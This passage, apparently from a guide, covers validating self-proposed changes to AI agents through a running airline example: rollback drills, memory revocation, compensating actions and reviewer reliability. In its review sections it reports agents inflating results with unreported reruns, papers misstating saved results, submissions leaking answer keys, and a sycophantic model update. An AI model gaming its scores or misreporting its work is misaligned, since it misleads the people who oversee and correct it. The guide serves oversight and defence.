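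The choice of tests matters as much as their number. Tayebati and colleagues replayed at most two protected sessions for each rule their agent proposed, and did not choose sessions related to the rule. They acknowledge that this can miss side effects outside those sessions. The airline should always include the tests closest to the change and add a random selection of the rest. If the change is a sentence about cancelling, the closest tests include those for refunds and rebookings.

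An agent can lose a safeguard without any change in its test scores. Suppose the airline's prompt has two separate instructions not to reveal another passenger's details. A proposer that wants a shorter prompt deletes one, and all the tests still pass because the other instruction still protects those details. Hamm and Zhang point out that no rule in their model would reject this deletion, and they cite a study by So, Liu and Long in which the damage appeared only when a different model ran the agent. The airline can test each safeguard with the others switched off and require a person to approve any deletion. It should also read a sample of ordinary conversations that resemble none of its tests, and add a test for each new kind of failure it finds.

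## Verifying that the change can be undone

Even if the airline's longer prompt, with its exceptions for customers who have already agreed and for group bookings, has passed every test so far, it could still do harm in live conversations, because the tests cover only what someone thought to measure. The airline would then want the old prompt back. Deleting a few lines takes seconds but doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as it did before. Before the full release, the airline should carry out a rollback and measure whether the earlier behavior returns.

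### Why a written plan is not enough

According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, returning to an old version most often fails because a data format or protocol has changed. For example, once the new version starts writing compressed files, the old version can't read them. Ordinary tests miss this problem because each version works well on its own. The airline would have this problem if its new version recorded who confirmed each cancellation in a field that the old version doesn't recognise.

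A test system can also hide such faults. In one AWS case, every service in the test system had only one server. In another, the team updated all the test servers at once. Neither test ran the old and new versions side by side, as happens during a real release.

Rollback is harder with agents because they also change their own memory, and researchers have done little work on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. *ChronoMem* (2026), which adds version control to agent memory, notes that existing memory benchmarks do not test a return to an earlier state. Some agent frameworks can rewind a session's history, but this does not restore long-term memory.

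### The rollback drill

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that rollback should be a tested recovery procedure, not an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt. Lonkar's framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tried on a real agent, but its advice on rollback matches ordinary software practice. For the airline, the drill has six steps:

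1. Save the complete old version.
2. Run a fixed set of probe tasks on it twice. The differences between the two runs give the noise floor.
3. Deploy the new version to a limited group and run the probes on it.
4. Keep it live until it has used every tool, saved some memories and been through every scheduled job.
5. Restore the old version from the saved copy, following the written instructions, and record how long this takes.
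6. Run the probes again and compare the outcomes with the first run.

The airline should do this first in a test copy of its systems with invented customers, where a failed restoration harms nobody. Someone who did not build the new version should carry out step 5, because the builder may fill gaps in the instructions from memory.

The saved copy has to include everything that affects the agent's behaviour:

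| Save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone has to reconstruct the old wording |
| Skills | The old prompt refers to a procedure that has changed |
| Memory | Notes written under the new prompt still guide the agent |
| Tool definitions | The old prompt calls a tool in a way that no longer works |
| Model weights | The old prompt runs on a model it was never tested with |
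| Settings, such as the model version and routing rules | Some customers still reach the new version |
| Data formats and conversion steps | The old version can't read recent records |

When a change alters a data format, AWS splits it into two releases. The first lets every server read the new format while still writing the old one. The second starts writing the new format. Engineers can safely undo either release, but once the second has written data, they can't return to the version that preceded both. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the two and checks that the first has reached every server.

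### Restoration fidelity and blast radius

Wang and Qi define two measures for a fixed set of probes, each of which the agent passes or fails:

restoration fidelity = probes with the same outcome after the rollback as before the change / all probes

blast radius = probes with a different outcome while the change was live / all probes

Suppose the airline's drill gives these results:

| Invented results on 100 probes | Same outcome as the first run | Different outcome |
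|---|---|---|
| Old version, run again with no change | 95 | 5 |
| New version while live | 80 | 20 |
| Old version after restoration | 95 | 5 |

Restoration fidelity is 95%, the same as the unchanged agent's agreement with itself between repeated runs, so there is no sign that the rollback failed. The blast radius is 20%, which is 15 points more than chance variation alone would produce.

With 100 probes, the difference between the first and last rows has a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way. To rule out a shortfall of 3 points, the airline would need at least 430 probes. It can check the restored prompt exactly by comparing the two files, so the probes mainly test everything else. Some probes should involve returning customers, because leftover memories would not show up in a conversation with a new customer.

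Wang and Qi measured both quantities on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. On 20 held-out tasks, the unchanged agent had a restoration fidelity of 0.95. After they deployed a prompt edit and then restored the stored prompt, the fidelity was again 0.95, with an interval of about 4 points either way for the difference. This is unsurprising because the restored prompt was identical to the original.

They then hid the old prompt and asked the optimiser to write an undo. A platform would be in this position if it had fine-tuned a model without keeping the earlier weights. The optimiser's three undos scored 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90 on 30 training tasks, compared with 0.98 for the unchanged agent. On average they fell 16 points short, with an interval of 7 to 27.

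The size of that shortfall is uncertain for other kinds of change. The three undos were close rewrites of one another, and Wang and Qi did not test changes to weights. All three undos also failed the acceptance gate, so the platform would not have installed them. But storing an old prompt takes almost no resources, so even this limited evidence is a good reason to do it. Wang and Qi conclude that a change should go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured its verifier's strength.

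To measure blast radius, or how many outcomes a change affects, researchers deployed accepted prompt changes one at a time and ran each on all 50 airline tasks. In the three cases with complete data, 12, 14 and 12 outcomes differed from the original agent's. After subtracting a noise floor of 8%, the changes altered 17% of outcomes on average (interval 8 to 27%). Of the 38 outcomes that differed, 20 went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so a team that watched only the average success rate would have thought the changes did almost nothing.

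Undoing the change would not repair those outcomes, because in live use the customers would already have received their answers. Blast radius also counts improvements, so it measures the extent of a change's effects rather than the harm it does. It covers only the probes, so the airline has to check its tool logs for wrongly issued refunds.

### What restoring the files leaves behind

Yi and colleagues' system keeps the previous version of a skill when an edit fails its tests, but they acknowledge that this cannot undo an action the agent has already taken. A bad version can also leave effects elsewhere in the system. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should cover the original memory, summaries, search indices, permissions, cached plans and shared documents, and should be followed by probes.

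Memory is a particular problem because agents turn old notes into new ones. If the airline's agent notes that a customer wants every passenger asked, it may later copy that note into a summary and then into a skill. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated source items in six memory systems. Afterwards, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items, including those derived from the source, stayed in use, and 92.4% to 99.7% of the later actions they examined still relied on invalid information. Both figures would have been 100% if the systems had done nothing, so their ordinary updates helped little.

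Zhao and colleagues' method first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, then rebuilds what it can and returns only the items that pass a check. This leaves no invalid item in use, provided that the system has recorded where each item came from. However, some memory is lost. The method restored only 5% to 45% of the items it considered for repair, depending on the benchmark and the type of change.

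Marking a memory as revoked is less reliable than withdrawing it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement. One outdated policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. None enforced the revocation in every case. Two systems returned both policies and always ranked the revoked one higher, and agents using those systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

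The airline could avoid both problems by restoring a snapshot of the whole memory, but it would then lose everything customers had told the agent since the snapshot, such as a new telephone number. It would do better to label each note with the prompt version that was live when the agent wrote it. Staff could then withdraw the notes from the faulty period and put back the harmless ones.

A fault can spread through training data to a model that never had the change that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many of these metaphors. Although GPT-5.5 never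 had the personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to reduce the mentions. Conversations from a faulty airline agent could pass on a more harmful habit in the same way, so the airline should keep those conversations out of training data until it knows what was wrong.

Later changes may also depend on the one being removed. For example, the exception for group bookings makes sense only if the prompt contains the confirmation rule. If the airline deletes only that rule, it gets an untested combination, which counts as a new candidate. Restoring the complete old prompt loses every useful edit made since, but it is safer in an emergency because the airline knows how that version performs.

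### Compensating for actions already taken

When the airline can't reverse an action, it may be able to compensate for it. Database engineers have a method for this called a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as splitting a long transaction into small steps and pairing each step with an operation that undoes its effects. The paper warns against leaving a language model to work out the compensating operation and its inputs after a failure, because the model may invent them.

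It is better to prepare the undo when building the tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that changes something has three parts: one saves what the undo will need, one makes the change, and one can reverse it. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first copies the contents, since nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. The system labels tools that send external mail or make payments as unrecoverable.

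*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests classifying every action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. For the airline, the list might begin like this:

| What the agent did | What the airline can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the wrong flight | Rebook the customer | The flight may be full |
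| Refunded too much | Ask for the money back | The customer may refuse |
| Emailed the wrong fee | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on the first email |
| Asked again until the deadline passed | Refund the lost fare | The customer may have booked elsewhere |

The last case is easy to miss because the agent took no action that a tool log would record. To find these customers, the airline has to search for conversations in which someone asked to cancel and no cancellation followed.

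Another option is to delay an action that can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026) tested this on a workflow that sent real emails, interrupting it in five ways, such as a tool failure or a timeout. With compensation alone, the workflow sent emails it should not have sent in four of the five cases. It sent no such emails when the system held each one until the workflow was complete.

Each system protects a single piece of work. CoAgent deletes its undo material once a session is complete, and Atomix releases the email once the workflow succeeds. The airline may discover a faulty prompt only a week later, so it should keep its undo records at least until the limited release is over.

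### How long real rollbacks took

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Live from | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
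| Prompt instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic doesn't attribute these changes to an improvement loop, but the prompt instruction closely resembles the airline's sentence. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regressions. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they immediately reverted the instruction.

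Almost all of the delay therefore came from finding the fault or deciding what to do about it. Users reported the lower reasoning effort soon after the change, but Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, and most users stayed on the default. The three faults also overlapped and affected different users, which made the complaints hard to tell from normal variation. Reverting the changes did not restore the allowance users had used up in the meantime, so Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as a compensating action.

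A rollback can also miss part of the system. In late August 2025, Anthropic changed how its models choose words, which exposed a fault in other software. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but for Claude Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault. The airline should list every place where the new version runs, including the Spanish-language line and any agent that copied the prompt, and run probes in each after a rollback.

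### Staged release and rollback thresholds

In a staged release, a small group of customers gets the new version first, which limits the harm while the airline looks for faults. Lonkar lists other possible limits, such as restricting which tools the agent may use, how many calls it may make and how much it may spend. An agent that can change records may need a stricter first stage, in which a person approves each action or the new version handles copies of real requests without acting on them.

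The new version must not change during this stage, since any edit makes it a new candidate. The airline also has to decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback and who may order one. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends starting the rollback automatically when a preset condition occurs, which avoids a debate while customers are affected.

Suppose 4% of customers who ask to cancel normally give up before the end of the conversation. The airline sends a tenth of its 2,000 monthly requests to the new prompt and restores the old one as soon as ten of the first 100 customers give up. If the new prompt makes no difference, this rule causes a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If the rate has tripled to 12%, the rule triggers a rollback about 77% of the time.

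Staff can check this count after every conversation without raising the false-alarm rate, because the rule already covers all 100 conversations. Collecting 100 requests takes about two weeks. At the tripled rate, about eight extra customers would give up in that time, compared with about 80 if every customer had the new prompt.

A single severe fault, such as the agent revealing another passenger's booking, should be enough to trigger a rollback. The airline depends on people to notice faults that no counter tracks. In 2025, Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but its tests did not pick up the degradation that users were reporting. The airline should therefore give customers in the first group an easy way to complain, and have staff read some of their conversations before the prompt goes to everyone.

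## What human reviewers should check, and how reliable review is

The airline's longer prompt solves more tasks than the old one and breaks little that worked before, and the airline has practised removing it. Programs can establish all of this by counting, but people have to decide whether the result justifies using the prompt with every customer. They get such decisions wrong often enough that the airline should test its reviewers too.

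### What the tests leave open

A high score means little if the scorer leaves out something important. The airline's scorer checks the final booking and whether the customer agreed before the agent cancelled. It doesn't check whether the customer understood the fee or needed four messages to get a simple answer. A reviewer can find such gaps fairly quickly by reading twenty ordinary conversations without looking at their scores.

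The explanation also has to fit the evidence. The reviewer can check this by reading the newly solved tasks and counting how many the old agent had failed because it cancelled too early.

Reviewers should also check whether the claim is broader than the evidence supports. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for a way to detect when a model's input data had changed. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, called this "a huge leap". The airline would make a similar leap if it concluded from tests of one model in English that a change "makes the agent more reliable".

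Finally, a person has to judge how harmful each kind of failure is. A wrongful cancellation on a full flight and a missed refund deadline are both failed tasks, but no test can determine how many missed deadlines are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful cancellation. The staff who handle refunds can probably judge this best.

### A one-page review file

A reviewer needs enough material to answer these questions without relying on the proposer. One page can hold it, with links to the conversations:

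| Item | Entry (all results invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The longer instruction raises the share of solved tasks by about 5 points (95% interval 1 to 9) |
| Exact change | Four added sentences: confirm before cancelling; do not ask again after a yes; cancel at once on an explicit request with under ten minutes left; accept the organiser's yes for a group. Both full prompts attached |
| Raw results | 350 new tasks, one run each. Both prompts solve 176, only the new one 33, only the old one 16, neither 125. All 700 conversations attached |
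| Failures | Of the 16 newly failed tasks, 2 are clearly worse after ten more runs under each prompt. In both, the customer asked about the fee minutes before a deadline and the agent cancelled |
| Candidates tried | 8 sentences in the first search, then 3 longer versions. Only this one ran on the 350 tasks |
| Regime | Current model, booking tools and refund rules, in English. Not tested with a second model |
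| Rollback | Took 12 minutes. 95 of 100 probes matched the first run, as they did with no change. Staff must withdraw the agent's saved notes separately |

Reviewers should spend the most time on the row on failures. Two losses among 192 previously solved tasks are well within any reasonable tolerance, so the prompt would pass an acceptance rule. But the proposer started this work because the agent cancelled flights when customers had only asked about the fee, and the exception for urgent requests has brought that fault back when customers have the least time to notice it.

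### Why a summary is not enough

The proposer's summary might have read "5-point gain, no significant regressions", which is hard to fault but omits the two cancellations. Agents' summaries can be much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none of it.

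Both models had inflated their scores by rerunning nearly identical training until chance produced a better result. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up left them out. A reviewer who had only the write-ups could not have corrected for the extra attempts. The number of candidates in the review file should therefore come from the system's logs, not from the proposer.

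Some agents misreport results far more often than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers and compared the papers with the saved results. They found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the airline would have to measure the rate for its own proposer.

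An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts was a poor safeguard. On papers submitted to the ICLR conference, it favoured accepting 76% of those that people had accepted, but also 52% of those they had rejected. Other AI reviewers, which could open the code and logs, scored the agents' papers 0.4 to 0.9 points lower on a ten-point scale, though part of that drop may come from using different reviewers.

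In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) asked people to review ten agent-written papers that an automated conference review had accepted. The human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The agents used models that are now very old, and the reviewers knew that AI had written every paper.

Accurate results don't guarantee a sound conclusion either. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, then asked people who had written those papers to review the results. One agent paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Yet Kirgis and colleagues checked the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had picked their test data by hand, run experiments too small to be conclusive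 and abandoned their best ideas within hours.

The agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, including the one about generalising from a few failed signals. But these were mixed with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so it is unknown whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work. The human graders knew who had written the papers and had already answered the questions their own way, which could have biased them, but the scores were low enough that bias is unlikely to explain them.

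### How well people and models judge research

Experts often disagree about which research is good. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

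*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. These scores yielded 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. The best model, Fable 5, picked the favourite in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model may be only slightly better than chance. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

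The 77% figure favours people because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement was 53%. More time might help both the researchers and Fable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable had used few tokens and no web search.

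If expert opinions about promising ideas vary this much, a single reviewer's general approval is weak evidence. The airline will learn more by asking reviewers specific questions they can answer from the file, such as how many of the 33 newly solved tasks involved an unwanted cancellation.

### Agents as checkers that run the code

Models do much better at specific checks, provided they can run something. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents from 35 laboratories do research for twelve weeks and review each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports results from a journal that the agents founded. The journal's referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation.

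These four counts give a verifier strength of about 0.07, where 0 means the verdict is unrelated to the truth. The referees tended to object and could barely tell a faulty draft from a repaired one.

Reading the code was far more effective. The journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

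A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. Because major criticisms were right about half the time, they are worth testing but are not enough to reject a change.

Human reviewers often skip checking the raw code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists comment on AI reviews of published papers. One of them writes that an AI reviewer found a coding error that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find.

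Running the code doesn't help much with interpretation. Among 552 of the agents' abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Agents also miss faults that depend on knowledge outside the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude caught every textbook bug in every run of small experiments with five planted bugs each. It caught between 0% and 100% of bugs that break a convention of the field, such as a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. An agent can recompute the airline's 5-point gain and search the logs for missing attempts, but someone who knows the refund rules should read the failures.

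### When good scores outweighed the testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the positive test results and released the update, completing the rollout on 25 April.

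The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the testers had not named the problem either. The favourable user ratings that outweighed the testers' doubts were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the sycophancy could have raised those ratings.

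OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how much weight a vague doubt deserves. If every vague doubt blocked a release, few changes would go out. A sensible compromise is to delay the release until someone has turned the doubt into a test. If the airline's staff find the new agent pushy, they can collect examples, agree on what bothers them and count how often it happens under each prompt.

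### Slow, deferential and overloaded

One objection to human review is that people can't keep up. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that within weeks produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five fields. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. Automated checking can add to reviewers' work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026), Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro reran the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles, and their system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. These discrepancies are not confirmed errors, so someone has to investigate each one that matters.

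Improvement loops are easier to manage if people review only the changes that have passed every automatic test. Even then, if each review took two hours (an invented figure), one person would need a 40-hour week to review the 20 useful changes from Karpathy's 700 experiments.

Under such pressure, reviewers can end up approving changes without really checking them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often humans reviewed code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, and below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once.

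Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention, though cleaner or longer changes could also lower the rate. AI authorship alone doesn't explain the decline, since the rate fell for both kinds of change.

Reviewers who make an effort can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the work is sound.

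Better presentation has not solved this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. AI-written reviews may not help either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews reported additional minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews had drawn their attention elsewhere. The airline's reviewers should therefore read the raw failures and write down their own concerns before they open any summary or AI review.

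### Testing and protecting the reviewers

The most useful remedy is to plant faulty changes in the review queue, because this shows whether reviewers catch faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this, along with tracking how often people overrule the agent and rotating reviewers between tasks. A low refusal rate could mean that the candidates are good or that nobody is reading them, and planted faults help to distinguish the two.

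The airline should plant the kinds of faults that real reviewers miss: a gain that doesn't match the raw results, a candidate count that leaves out failed attempts, and an exception that contradicts the refund policy. It should also include corrected versions of the same files, because the text-only referees in the 936-agent study would have looked competent if tested only on faulty drafts. The planted files must never reach the live system, and the reviewers should know that some exist but not which ones.

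A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of the share of faults reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 8 of 10, their true detection rate could be from 44% to 97%. With 24 of 30, the range is 61% to 92%. The airline would have to collect results over several months, and even then the rate would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

Sampling makes the workload manageable, but it shouldn't be the only protection against serious harm. Suppose that 10 of 200 accepted changes are harmful and the airline reviews a random 20 in depth (invented numbers). The sample has a 66% chance of containing at least one harmful change, so the airline will probably learn that it has a problem. On average, however, nine of the ten will be outside the sample.

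A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers judge separately. If each catches 70% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. In practice, they tend to miss the same difficult faults, as do AI reviewers built on the same model. The two should write down their verdicts before discussing them, as the researchers in TASTE did. Their agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion, though part of the rise came from keeping only the confident judgments. Neither reviewer should benefit from the change going live, so an engineer whose target is the success rate should not review it.

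These checks only matter if the reviewers can stop a release. OpenAI's testers had noticed something, but the company released the update anyway. It has since committed to blocking launches over such observations, even when user tests look good. At the airline, the old prompt should stay in place until a named person approves the new one, and a manager who overrules a refusal should have to sign for the decision and give a reason.

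The reviewer who finds the two wrongful cancellations should reject the prompt despite its 5-point gain. The proposer can try another wording, which would be a new candidate. The reviewer may also see a solution that the proposer had no power to suggest, such as having the airline charge the fee that applied when the customer first asked to cancel. The agent could then always take the time to confirm, and the exception for urgent requests would be unnecessary.

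## Matching validation to risk and reuse, and keeping the record

Suppose the airline adopts the reviewer's idea of fixing the fee when the customer first asks to cancel, and removes the exception for urgent requests. The prompt then passes the same checks and gains 5 points on 600 new tasks, with an interval of 2 to 8 (invented results). Reaching this result took thousands of conversations and several weeks. A proposer can write forty changes in a night, but most of them don't justify that much work.

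### What should raise the requirement

Asking for "more testing" of risky changes is too vague, because different risks call for different checks.

| What raises the requirement | Low | High | What to strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | The customer answers one more question | The customer loses the fare | Negative cases and a limit on false admits |
| Difficulty of undoing it | A saved prompt | Sent emails, overwritten weights | Rollback drill and staged release |
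| Number of later uses | One agent | Twenty agents copy the sentence | Independent repetition |
| Distance from the tested regime | Same model and tools | Another language or model | Reproduction in the new setting |
| Weakness of the verifier | A program that compares bookings | A judge that nobody has tested | Labelled conversations and human review |

A good result in one row doesn't make up for a bad one in another. Running more test tasks won't undo a sent email, and an easy rollback doesn't help if the verifier can't detect a problem.

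In the table below, each row also needs the checks from the rows above it:

| Change | Additional checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of a private assistant whose user reads every draft | Save the old prompt and compare a dozen drafts | The user |
| Prompt of a live agent that only answers questions | Written claim, tested scorer, paired test on new tasks, tests of earlier abilities, staged release | The acceptance rule, if the verifier is strong enough |
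| Prompt of an agent that cancels and refunds | Negative cases for each costly action, rollback drill | A named person |
| Skill or finding that other teams will copy | Independent repetition, a test in each new regime | The owner of the shared library |
| Weights of the airline's own model | Repeated training on newly collected data, saved old weights, tests far from the intended change | A named person who has read the failures |
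| Weights of a widely used model | Outside testers, use by staff before release, monitoring afterwards | A group that can stop the release and doesn't profit from it |

These tiers are a judgement, and a team with different risks could reasonably define them differently. An edit's length is a poor guide to its tier. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter answers was a single line in a prompt, but it affected users of a very popular coding agent.

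### Confidence, harm and reuse

Suppose a change that works brings a gain of 1 and a change that doesn't work does harm of 3, both in the same unit. If p is the probability that the change works, its expected value is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3.

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 64% of the changes that passed one test were real improvements, compared with about 97% of those that passed two. If a real improvement gains 1 unit and a false one loses 3, the expected value of adopting a change is 0.64 − 1.08 = −0.44 after one test and 0.97 − 0.09 = +0.88 after two. The change is therefore worth adopting only after it passes the second test.

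The expected value is zero when p equals harm / (gain + harm), which here is 75%. The required confidence rises quickly with the harm:

| Harm if the change doesn't work (gain = 1) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to break even | 50% | 75% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

When the harm is thirty times the gain, even two passed tests only bring the airline to about break-even.

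The example is pessimistic in one respect, because many useless changes do no harm. If half of them are harmless, the expected value after one test is 0.64 − 0.18 × 3 = +0.10. It may therefore be sensible to keep a change after one test if it can't do much damage.

Reuse multiplies both results:

| Expected value | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| After one test | −0.44 | −4.4 |
| After two tests | +0.88 | +8.8 |

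The airline pays for the second test only once, however many agents use the change. Of the 125 changes that passed the first test, 64 real improvements and about 2 useless changes also pass the second, together worth about 57. Without the second test, the airline would do best to use none of the 125, so the test is worth about 57/125 = 0.46 per candidate for each agent that will use the change. If testing a candidate costs as much as a gain of 2, the test is worth running for five agents but not for one.

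Multiplying by ten assumes that the change works equally well for all ten agents. If confidence falls to 70% for agents that run on another model, each copy has an expected value of −0.2, and the expected loss from nine such copies is larger than the expected gain from the original. The copies also tend to fail together. A change with a 97% chance of working still has a 3% chance of causing a total harm of 30 across the ten agents, so the airline should introduce the copies a few at a time.

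### Wang and Qi's rule for unattended changes

How much of this can run without a person? Wang and Qi propose a rule with two conditions. A change may go live unattended only if

g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min.

Here g is 0 if the platform can undo the change by restoring the old version, and 1 if it has kept no old version and would have to generate an undo, which the same verifier would have to approve. The verifier's measured strength is σ, and σ_min is the lowest strength the platform accepts.

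Wang and Qi argue that a strong verifier and an easy rollback can't substitute for each other. Even a strong verifier makes mistakes, and those could be permanent if the old version wasn't kept. If rollback is easy but the verifier is weak, the loop would keep installing and removing changes without improving.

Under the rule, the platform admits a change, rejects it because it is worse, or refuses to decide because a condition is unmet or unmeasured. When it refuses to decide, it records which condition is missing and sends the change to a person. If the evaluation can't run, no change goes live, and no part of the system can skip the evaluation.

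On their platform, edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills may go live without a person's approval. Changes to weights need approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because a language model judges the changes and such judges can fail without any error message. A filter for training data is off by default because no safe threshold worked for every agent.

Wang and Qi's data do not establish a single value for σ_min. In their simulation with deliberately weakened verifiers, the strength below which choices started to get worse was 0.41, 0.56 or 0.49, depending on whether the platform averaged 60, 30 or 15 runs per candidate. Their judge's strength of 0.70 is above all three values, but its interval extends down to 0.36, which is below all of them. A cautious airline with the same judge would have to have a person review every change until it had tested the judge on more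 tasks.

To set its own threshold, the airline would follow their procedure:

1. Decide how large a loss from a badly chosen change is tolerable, for example 2 percentage points.
2. Collect candidate prompts that differ clearly in quality. If all are about equally good, even a random choice loses little, and the experiment can't show how strong the verifier has to be.
3. Weaken a trusted verifier step by step and measure how much worse its choices become.
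4. Take the lowest strength at which the upper end of the interval for the loss stays within the limit.

In Wang and Qi's airline experiment, the average loss was 0.3 points at a strength of 0.6 and 1.6 points at 0.4. The procedure uses the upper end of the interval, so an average below a 2-point limit isn't enough to set the threshold near 0.4. Their candidates differed too little for 20 test tasks to give a usable interval.

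Checking the separate limit on false admits also requires more tasks. All of the judge's false admits came from one task, so counting tasks instead of runs raises the upper bound on its false-admit rate from about 20% to about 37%.
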